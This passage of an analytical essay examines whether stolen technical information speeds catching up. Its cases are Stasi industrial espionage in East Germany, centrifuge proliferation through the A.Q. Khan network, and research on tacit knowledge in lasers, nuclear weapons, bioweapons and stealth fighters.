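The megabit chip was a single, politically favoured project, so it is a poor guide to what espionage did for the rest of the economy. The Stasi's database allows a broader test. It lists 189,725 items of scientific and technical information received between 1968 and 1989, with dates, sources and keywords. Half of the 2,968 informants supplied four items or fewer, whereas one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

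Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign these reports to 16 industrial sectors. Computers and electronics received 100,279 of them, three times as many as chemicals, the next largest. They then estimated total factor productivity in each sector of both Germanies, which is output after allowing for the labour and capital used to produce it. Their main equation is, in simplified form:

change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (reports ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × ln(W/E) + sector and year effects

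W and E are West and East German productivity. The change covers the next three years, and the reports come from the previous three. The patent term stands in for each side's own research, and the third term accounts for the fact that sectors far behind tend to catch up anyway. If stolen information helped East Germany, ρ should be negative.

In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), a sector that received one standard deviation more information saw its productivity gap narrow by 7.3 percentage points, according to a summary by ITIF (2022), an American think tank. The paper's main result is that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. If East German productivity was about 35 per cent of the West German level in 1989, as the 2017 paper implies, it would have been about 30 per cent without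 the espionage.

Spies may have had more to steal in sectors where West Germany was advancing quickly, or the Stasi may have concentrated on sectors it expected to do well. The economists therefore re-estimated the effect using only the variation from informants already active in 1970, and then using the variation caused by productive informants dropping out. Both methods gave larger effects than the main one. They also checked whether Stasi reports predicted productivity growth in 18 other developed countries, which did not receive them, and found no general pattern.

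The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. With only 16 sectors, chance can affect the results a lot. The main estimate passes a strict statistical test, but Glitz and Meyersson show in the online appendix that the two informant-based estimates and an estimate over five-year periods do not. The headline estimate also grew between versions. The June 2017 figures imply that East German productivity would have been about 6 per cent lower without espionage, while ITIF (2020) reports 10.3 per cent from a later 2017 version. The estimated effect of each report hardly changed between June 2017 and publication, so most of the increase presumably comes from how the economists calculated what East German productivity would have been without spying.

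Most of the benefit came from the 2.8 per cent of graded reports that Stasi evaluators rated "very valuable". But sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents of their own.

ITIF estimates that the espionage returned more than 500 to 1, based on an €11 million programme that created €5.8 billion. This counts what the intelligence service spent, but not what it cost to put the information to use. The ratio therefore helps a government decide whether to fund more espionage, but is little help in deciding whether to build a chip industry.

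### Which sectors gained most

A single report had the largest effect in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West. Glitz and Meyersson split their observations into four groups by the initial gap. The effect per report was about twelve times as large in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the largest, where they could not distinguish it from zero. They think engineers in the closer sectors were better able to use what they received.

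Electronics was far behind, but it received so many reports that its total gain was still large. ITIF puts the gain at 41 per cent, and the June 2017 version implies about 28 per cent. Yet East German electronics fell further behind West Germany's. In the 2017 estimates, West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, when it would have been 6.6 times without espionage.

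The appendix gives averages for each sector over the period:

| Sector | Stolen reports per €1 million of output | West German output per worker, as a multiple of East German | West German productivity growth over three years | East German productivity growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 5.3 | 7.2 | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| Chemicals | 2.2 | 3.3 | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Textiles and clothing | 1.4 | 9.5 | 7.5% | 11.6% |
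| Motor vehicles | 1.2 | 5.9 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Machine building | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.4% | 6.3% |

(Growth rates are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages.)

East German machine builders gained on their Western rivals partly because those rivals were improving slowly. East German electronics firms had ten times as much stolen information for their size as the machine builders did, and their productivity also rose, but West German electronics advanced more than three times as fast as West German machine building. A stolen method for making a pump or a plastic can stay useful for a decade, whereas chips lose their value much sooner and the equipment needed to make them keeps changing.

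The sector figures also measure productivity across the electronics industry, not success with one chip. An industry can become 28 per cent more productive by making better radios, instruments and simple circuits, and still be unable to produce an advanced memory chip at a reasonable price.

### Embargo, planning and the moving target

Most East German copies appeared several years after the originals.

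| Western original | First sold | East German copy | First made | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zilog Z80 processor | 1976 | U880 | 1980 | 4 |
| Intel 80286 processor | 1982 | U80601 | 1989 | 7 |
| MicroVAX II computer | 1985 | K 1820 | 1990 | 5 |
| Toshiba one-megabit memory | 1986 | U61000 | 1988 | 2 |

The two-year lag for the memory chip understates the gap, because it compares a few East German chips with Toshiba's mass production. Intel had already released two newer generations of its processor by the time the copy appeared.

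Suppose leading chipmakers introduce a new generation every three years, and a copier needs five years to obtain a chip, work out how to make it and equip a factory. Even if every copy succeeds, the copier stays five years behind, which is more than one generation. If prices also fall by 30 per cent a year, the copy enters the market at about a sixth of the original price, and the leaders have had five years to improve their yield. Espionage can shorten the early stages, but equipping the factory still takes time. Delay mattered less for the atomic bomb, because a copy of the 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1949.

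An embargo does more damage when the product keeps changing. If it adds two years to equipping each factory, it delays an unchanging product only once, but a chipmaker reaches every new generation of chips two years later than it otherwise would. CoCom probably had this effect on East Germany. The country of about 16 million people had to develop both chips and the machines to make them, while Western firms bought their machines from specialist suppliers in several countries.

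But much of the lag would probably have existed without CoCom. West German workers produced about 9.5 times as much as East German workers in textiles and almost ten times as much in furniture, both larger gaps than in electronics. Textile and furniture factories needed little that CoCom restricted. Differences in product quality and prices affect such comparisons, but the gaps suggest that the economic system could leave an industry far behind even without an embargo on its main inputs. This fits the CIA's 1986 view of Soviet chipmaking.

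*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* also tests whether stolen information was worth more in sectors where East Germany imported much less than West Germany. It might have been if the embargo was the main obstacle, because the information could substitute for the missing goods. Glitz and Meyersson found no significant difference. One explanation they offer is that know-how is also more useful to a firm that can import the equipment to go with it, so the two effects may cancel out. However, their measure covers all imports and might miss the effect of a few forbidden machines.

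Central planning hampered chipmaking, and *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) describes the espionage as an attempt to make up for missing market incentives as well as missing foreign knowledge. The Stasi also hindered the engineers it was supplying. Buthmann, who studied its security checks on staff at Carl Zeiss Jena, describes their disastrous effect on the firm's selection of employees and their motivation. The Stasi even tried to influence how people organised their work. Engineers solve low yield by comparing results and discussing failures, so secrecy of this kind must have been especially harmful in a chip factory.

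The evidence doesn't show how many years of the lag each cause accounts for. Planning probably accounts for most of the general productivity gap, while the embargo mattered more for the newest chips, which depended on the best machines. Rapid Western progress made both problems worse.

German reunification in 1990 ended the embargo and the planned economy together, so it can't be used to separate their effects either. It also exposed the factories to world prices. The Erfurt microelectronics group, which had made the copied processors, could not sell most of its products on the world market, and many of its plants closed in 1991, according to Wikipedia's *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*. Parts of the Erfurt and Dresden operations survived as commercial chipmakers. Park traces the hundreds of technology firms that later settled between Dresden and Chemnitz to the Politburo's decision of 1986.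 The programme failed to produce an affordable megabit chip, but it trained engineers whom later employers could hire.

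## 1975 to 2004: stolen centrifuge designs and the parts needed to build them

East German engineers repeatedly finished copying chips after Western firms had replaced them. Uranium centrifuges go out of date far more slowly. A centrifuge designed in Europe around 1970 could still make bomb material in 2004, so a country that stole the design could take decades to build it. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all obtained European centrifuge know-how between 1975 and 2003, with very different results. Pakistan had highly enriched uranium within about eight to eleven years. Libya placed the largest order of the four but never enriched any uranium.

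### What a centrifuge plant needs

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder, or rotor, filled with a gas made from uranium. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches only a small amount of gas, and only slightly, engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next. A plant that supplies several bombs a year needs thousands of centrifuges.

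The parts are hard to make because the machines spin so fast. Rotors must be very strong for their weight, so builders use special steels or composites such as carbon fibre. The machines also need precise bearings and magnets, as well as frequency converters, also called inverters, to supply their motors with the right kind of current. In the 1970s few firms could make any of these well. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) counts roughly 100 different components in one later model, so a plant with 10,000 machines would need about a million parts.

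Captured German and Austrian scientists developed the modern centrifuge in the Soviet Union after World War II. One of them, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, repeated the work in the United States in the late 1950s. By 1960 the American government had persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep further research secret, as Burr recounts in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*. The basic idea was already public, but the designs of the improved European machines of the next decade were not.

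### Pakistan buys before the rules change

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole plans for Urenco's centrifuges while working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He also sent home lists of equipment, and officials in Pakistan quietly began buying key components, according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix*, a 1986 MERIP magazine article. The article dates his return to Pakistan to 1975, but Khan's newspaper memoir, *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, gives December 1976. The later date would make his subsequent progress even faster.

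Pakistan had little precision industry, so it bought what it could not make. A Swiss firm sold it a unit for turning uranium into gas and back into a solid, which filled three Hercules transport planes. Export rules hardly interfered. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, had agreed to sell goods on a "trigger list" only under international inspection. But according to the National Security Archive (2011), the list covered specifically nuclear goods and left out dual-use ones such as inverters, which ordinary factories also buy.

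In 1978 British officials discovered that Pakistan was buying inverters from the British operation of an American firm, Emerson Electric. Britain banned their export that November, too late to stop one shipment, and asked other governments to do the same. The United States sent about 300 diplomatic protests to supplier countries over the next three years. A West German diplomat replied that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a lot of equipment there.

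A confidential British note from that year, summarised in *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023), warned that Pakistan would need much longer to make inverters than to buy them. But Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy them, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). The imported inverters served as models and could run the first centrifuges while the engineers learned. Much of the extra time predicted in the British note may therefore not have delayed the project.

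Khan writes that his team worked on every stage at once, ordering equipment, building prototypes, setting up a pilot plant and planning the main plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. In a television interview reported in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009), he said that the team first enriched uranium on 6 April 1978, reached 90 per cent enrichment by early 1983 and had a weapon ready in December 1984. Khan had an interest in making the programme look fast and successful. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Nuclear Weapon Archive, 2001) describes serious start-up problems at Kahuta and reports that American intelligence dated the first highly enriched uranium to 1986.

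In either version, Khan's team needed two or three years to enrich any uranium, and then another five to eight to enrich it highly. By the time it first enriched uranium, the team had the design, working examples and many of the imported parts. Building thousands of machines and keeping them running together seems to have taken Pakistan the most time.

An American forecast gives a rough idea of how much delay the controls caused. In January 1979, two months after the British ban, intelligence analysts expected Pakistan to test a bomb made with enriched uranium by 1983, with 1984 "more likely". Khan's dates match this almost exactly. By the American dates, even the enriched uranium came about two years later than forecast, which either the start-up problems or the embargo could explain. However, the analysts knew about the ban and may already have allowed for some delay.

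Pakistan may not have needed Kahuta for its first bombs. Khan said in a statement, described in Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*, that in 1982 China provided enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs, along with a basic weapon design. If so, China's help let Pakistan bypass the controls on centrifuge parts, though only for two weapons.

### Iraq hires the experts

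Iraq relied more on foreign specialists, who could answer questions that stolen drawings left open. The German firm H+H sold Iraq equipment, acted as its purchasing agent and helped bring in German centrifuge experts, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*.

Even so, Iraq's own timetable was slow. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi officials gave United Nations inspectors a plan that began with tests on various models between 1987 and 1991. A centrifuge factory was to open at the end of 1991, followed by a cascade of 100 machines in 1993 and one of 500 in 1996. The war and the inspections ended the programme before either cascade was built.

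A shortage of rotor material does not seem to explain this timetable. Exportcontrols.info reports that in 1995, after General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected, Iraq handed over 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges. The two planned cascades would have used 600 centrifuges. Iraq may still have lacked other parts, but the plan suggests that the slow steps were getting a prototype to work and then manufacturing it.

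Khan also offered to help Iraq. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait and three months before the Gulf War began, an intermediary told Iraqi intelligence that Khan would supply designs, assist with enrichment and obtain materials from Western Europe through a company in Dubai. The managers of the Iraqi bomb programme suspected a trap and asked for a sample. The managers later told inspectors that they never received one, according to Albright and Hinderstein.

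### The Khan network and Iran

By then Khan had turned Pakistan's buying network into a selling one. Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge model, the P1, with the more advanced P2, which left Khan with old machines to sell. His suppliers in Europe and elsewhere gained more customers. By the late 1990s the network could offer centrifuges, the equipment to make them, and weapon designs.

Iran became the network's first major customer in 1987, buying centrifuge designs and samples. In 1994 and 1995 the network sent two containers of P1 centrifuges, and by 1996 Iran also had drawings of the P2. The two sides held 13 official meetings between 1994 and 1999. When international inspectors first saw the Iranian machines, in February 2003, they recognised a modified Dutch design. Albright and Hinderstein think the network's help let Iran skip many difficult research steps.

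Iran still made slow progress. It told inspectors in October 2003 that it had tested centrifuges with small amounts of uranium gas between 1999 and 2002. In April 2006, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Iran had enriched uranium to the level that power reactors use. That was 19 years after the first purchase, more than twice as long as Pakistan needed, by Khan's account, to reach weapon grade.

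Politics accounts for some of those years. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, and after 2003 it suspended enrichment for a time under agreements with European governments. But the first large delivery came seven years after Iran got the drawings, and eight years later the inspectors found its plant still at an early stage. Iran evidently spent most of the time turning drawings, samples and surplus parts into machines it could build in quantity. Export controls must have slowed this, though nobody has separated their effect from that of money, priorities and inexperience.

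### Libya buys almost everything

Libya had money and uranium, the input whose shortage had held Stalin back. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of concentrated uranium ore from Niger. In the early 1980s it hired a foreign expert to develop a centrifuge, but his Libyan team had not produced a working one when he left in 1992, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), a report by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspection agency.

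In January 1984 Khan offered to sell centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who turned him down because he thought Libya lacked the people and industry to use it. Libya changed its mind around 1990 and received some drawings and components in January 1991. The Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Some of it later went to Iran.

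Libya returned to the network in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Its technicians completed their first successful test of a single machine by October 2000. They then started to install three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

Meanwhile Libya had ordered 5,000 of the more advanced P2 centrifuges and then doubled the order. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant of that size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Parts began to arrive in large numbers in December 2002, but they did not include rotors. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the *BBC China*, a German ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, diverted to Italy. Arms Control Today reports that the searchers missed one container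 of advanced components. Libya gave up the programme that December.

The P2 plant failed because Libya had no rotors for it, although the network had been delivering P2 parts for only a year and might have sent rotors later. Missing rotors cannot explain the slow work on the P1, since 20 of those machines arrived assembled. That work was slow because Libya lacked experienced people and their tacit knowledge. Libya also had no way to turn its ore into uranium gas. It bought about two tonnes of the gas through the network, but a large plant would have needed a steady supply.

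Most of these dates come from Libya itself. The IAEA called Libya's account of the P2 purchases "consistent" with the agency's findings, but used the weaker phrase "not inconsistent" for its account of the years before 1995.

| State | Design obtained | First enrichment | Useful output | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | About 1975, by theft | April 1978 | Highly enriched uranium, 1983 or 1986 | Running thousands of machines together |
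| Iraq | Before 1991, through foreign experts | Tests on models only | None | Developing and manufacturing a machine |
| Iran | 1987, by purchase | Small tests, 1999 to 2002 | Reactor-grade uranium, 2006 | Turning drawings and samples into a plant |
| Libya | 1991, by purchase | None | None | Finding skilled people, then rotors |

### How suppliers and buyers responded to each other

In 1978 Britain wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to add dual-use goods to its list, but the members agreed only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's programme. Until then each government decided for itself which of these exports to stop, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. The United States and Britain had to persuade the other governments case by case.

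Buyers also changed what they ordered, since the purpose of a steel tube or a roll of carbon fibre may be less obvious than that of a finished centrifuge. Pakistan bought unfinished steel tubes from a Dutch firm in the 1970s, and Iraq stockpiled raw material. The Khan network divided Libya's order among firms in many countries, and some suppliers may not have known who the customer was. The IAEA traced the manufacture and shipping to 13 countries, from Switzerland to Malaysia.

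The third response was to make the parts at home. Khan boasted that Pakistan switched to its own production when Western countries embargoed "even the most harmless items". He exaggerated when he called the programme truly indigenous. Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2006 that it still depended on foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments. Libya also planned to make its own parts, and with its P2 order it bought a workshop for making centrifuge components, equipped largely with machine tools and furnaces from or through Spain and Italy. Some of this equipment was not on any control list, but it was good enough because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions for almost every part.

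Those instructions weakened the controls. A government that restricts rotors and bearings assumes that the buyer cannot make them, but a thief who takes the manufacturing process as well as the design needs only general-purpose tools and people who can use them. By 2003 Libya had the instructions and the tools, but probably too few people who could use them.

Export controls could also reveal what a state was doing. British customs officers uncovered Pakistan's enrichment programme through a pattern of suspicious purchases, while American analysts expected Pakistan to use plutonium. King's College London points out that inspectors can compare governments' reports of nuclear exports with what the receiving state has declared. If a state makes its own parts, there are fewer purchases and exports to detect.

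### Kemp's argument

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s "without foreign assistance or access to export-controllable materials". If he is right, controls on special parts cannot stop a determined state from enriching uranium, however well governments enforce them.

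Kemp contrasts the centrifuge with the older American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. According to a passage quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

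His main evidence is a historical study of 21 centrifuge programmes, which he told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts the number that acquired them without outside help at 13 of 20. Australia's programme, for instance, began in the 1960s with two engineers and had at most six researchers during its first three years.

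Kemp also cites secret American and British government studies. In one early American study, the contractor Union Carbide found that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small hidden plant for a few weapons. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* adds that, according to the company, even a relatively underdeveloped country could build one, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

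Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, had argued nearly the opposite, that few states seeking nuclear weapons had managed without acquiring key equipment, materials and technology abroad. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, observes that even China, India and Pakistan continue to buy such goods illicitly. Neither was answering Kemp, and their evidence is compatible with his. States may buy parts abroad because imports are quicker or better, even when they could manage without them. But if capable states still take the trouble to smuggle, doing without imports must put them at some disadvantage.

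None of the four programmes is a clean test of Kemp's claim, because all of them drew on more advanced European designs. A stolen design can make a state more dependent on a chokepoint than a cruder design would, because the state also needs the materials the stolen design calls for. Libya's P2 machines, for example, needed special steel rotors, which a simpler centrifuge of its own might not have required.

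Libya's first attempt, with the foreign expert, is the closest to a test of Kemp's claim, and it produced no working centrifuge in about ten years. Kemp attributes such failures to states not knowing how to run a research programme, which he says was true of Libya and possibly Iraq. Libya also took three years to test machines that were already assembled, which supports his explanation because it was not short of parts. But this explanation narrows his claim from "nearly all states" to nearly all states that can organise such research, and it is hard to tell in advance which those are.

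A related weakness is that his survey of centrifuge programmes leaves out states that considered one and decided it was too hard, as Libya did in 1984. It also includes programmes that reached very different stages. Australia built centrifuges but never a production plant, and Pakistan spent most of its time getting from centrifuges to a production plant.

Kemp is more persuasive on why so few states have the bomb. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build bombs, so controls on parts cannot have held them back. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. By his count, only nine of its members are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining.

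Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. According to Nextgov, he thinks they limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges and can further hinder a state that already organises research badly. He also recognises, as Jenkins points out, that controls can force a state to develop its own centrifuge and spend time solving the problems that arise. For a competent state, though, this extra time is the most delay that controls can cause.

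## 1974 to 2019: research on why documents are not enough

Since the early 1970s, sociologists have studied problems like Libya's shortage of skilled centrifuge builders, starting with a much simpler machine. Their work suggests that a builder has to obtain skill separately from the design, just as it has to obtain materials and machine tools.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, puts the cost of the equipment at £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

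Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve links through which the skill had passed, four of which involved longer stays, such as visiting fellowships and student placements. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

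Scientists held some information back. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article gives enough to prove you have done the work, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Competing universities answered visitors' questions but volunteered little. The builders also didn't fully understand why their own lasers worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. Another laboratory tried to follow this advice and found it impossible, losing perhaps six months and £2,000 by Collins's estimate. Meanwhile, a British laboratory got its laser working with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

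Collins admitted that the laser was an unusually good illustration because the field was new and few physicists could have learned the necessary skills as students. He did not claim that it was impossible to build the laser without help. A British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version within six months of the Canadians, so a capable group could sometimes replace teaching with its own experiments. Another British laboratory failed to build the laser and bought one. The owner of a finished product, whether a laser or a stolen AI model, can skip most of this learning, although someone still has to know how to run it.

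### Bomb designers and their judgement

Mackenzie and Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, later applied the idea to nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, they argue that the bomb could be "uninvented". If the current designers died without training successors, the physics textbooks would survive, but a new generation would have to learn the rest much as the original inventors did.

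MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* sets out their evidence, much of it from interviews with American weapons designers. The designers said that even their best computer programs left out part of the physics, so an experienced person had to judge which results to trust. A newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't.

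Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to say that only testing could maintain their skill. But colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that their programs could replace it. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, so their testimony may not apply to simpler ones.

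History provides a second kind of evidence. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had expected to be simple. Later programmes were no faster:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
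|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

These times include the production of fissile material, so they are poor evidence about design skill. Plutonium production probably set the date of the Soviet test, and the designers may not have delayed it. Their work was still laborious. Khariton, who led the design team, asked for 70 people, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". This seems to contradict Kurchatov's letter about the labour espionage had saved, but Khariton was talking about the bomb itself, while Kurchatov was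 responsible for the whole project. Khariton also had an interest in stressing his own team's work.

Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos. They helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. In 1944 the planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The veterans knew what the finished bomb should look like, but they had not worked on every part of it and often did not know how to make the parts. The programme also took longer because the Americans had kept the detailed experimental results and British government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff.

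The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, is a better test because it didn't have to produce its own fissile material. It opened in September 1952 with access to the documents from Los Alamos, but few of its staff had designed a weapon before and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first three nuclear tests were disappointing, and its first success came in March 1955. However, its designers had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so this case shows how hard it was to design something new with a full set of documents, which is a somewhat different problem from copying a stolen design.

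The first tests in the other countries all seem to have succeeded, even in countries that had never employed an experienced designer, which counts against the stronger versions of the argument. A capable state could therefore recreate the skill, given enough people and time. Later builders could also buy computers and instruments that the first ones had to make. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their idea still has followers in disarmament research. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

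### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb using only public sources. They stood in for the "Nth country", whichever state might next want nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists had access to computers but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. The work took about three person-years, and the laboratory staged a hypothetical test of the final design in April 1967. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the experienced designer who edited the report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

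In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) concludes that there is no evidence the design would have worked as planned, and guesses that it would have produced a few kilotons at most. Government reviewers have blacked out most of the experiment's report, but in the fragments that remain, two Livermore experts appear to say that the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. In a document released since Wellerstein wrote, Frank tells officials that the experiment was a success. This weakens Wellerstein's case slightly, because the laboratory's own view was more favourable than he could have known. The details that would settle the matter are still secret.

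Even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a laboratory. The report put the cost of the plutonium facilities at about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Three person-years of design work cost almost nothing beside that, so stealing a basic bomb design in 1967 would have saved a competent state very little money. But if the design's owner had tested it, the state would also have known that it worked. Khariton's team had chosen to copy the American bomb for that reason, although it was already working on a bomb of its own.

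The experiment is consistent with the research on skill. When someone asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They had learned how to do research, and they never had to make anything. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

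### Bioweapons and the organisation of work

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a programme can have both the information and the experts and still fail, because success also depends on how managers organise the work. Her later book compares the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes with the smaller programmes of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Eden, Egert and colleagues review the book in *ISSF Roundtable 9-3* (2016) and summarise many of its cases.

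The United States and the Soviet Union both suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams, even within their own programmes. Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble when it moved its operations out of Tokyo for security reasons. American managers coordinated their programme badly and reorganised it several times. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning and secrecy encouraged staff to follow the "correct" procedure, and some faked results. The Stasi's interference at Carl Zeiss Jena did similar harm.

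Secrecy especially hampers a thief, who has to hide the project as well as learn from it. A covert programme can't easily let its teams compare notes, which is how they would normally discover what the documents leave out. But the Soviet programme produced weapons agents on a very large scale despite its inefficiency, so a state willing to spend enough can make up for some bad management.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

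Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation no longer saves time or money, based partly on a comparison between two rising powers. Imperial Germany set out to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, and succeeded quickly. The Dreadnought entered service in 1906 and the first comparable German ship in 1909. China set out to match American stealth fighters and took longer. The American F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 about twelve years later, and Gilli and Gilli doubt that the J-20 is its equal.

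Andrea and Mauro Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. Andrea Gilli told Gady, a journalist at The Diplomat, that a modern imitator needs a far more advanced industry than its predecessors did, and that the know-how now belongs to "a myriad of individuals". Mauro Gilli added that modern weapons have hundreds of thousands of components, and that tiny errors in some of them can be catastrophic. A part that works perfectly on its own may corrode because of the metal next to it, so the imitator also has to learn how to fit everything together. He thinks political will does not shorten this process much, and his main example is China's long effort to make its own jet engines.

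Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, think cyber espionage helps, but less than most commentators suppose. Stolen files may be out of date, omit details or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider, and they may not explain how to produce a material or assemble the whole aircraft. The brothers conclude that China still faces an expensive process of trial and error.

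The article drew several replies, including *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in the same journal. The political scientist Robert Farley questioned whether a battleship and a fighter could be compared. His doubt is reasonable, because Germany was already a leading industrial country in 1906, whereas China was still catching up when it began work on the J-20. Gilli and Gilli answer that the comparison favours their opponents, because foreign investment, foreign trade and large-scale espionage helped China. But these advantages may not have made up for China's weaker starting position, so complexity probably accounts for only part of the nine extra years.

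Farley also pointed out, in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), that governments impose export controls because technological barriers alone are not high enough. If the controls work, they cause some of the delay that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity. The brothers replied in the three-part *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). They noted that a Soviet physicist had published the key theory of stealth in 1962, that Russia and China had examined an American stealth aircraft lost over Serbia, and that Chinese spies had sought the rest since the 2000s. Yet the United States, they wrote, was still "unrivaled" in stealth. This is strong evidence that published theory, a wreck and stolen files were not enough. It doesn't show whether China lacked skill or lacked materials and machines that it could not buy.

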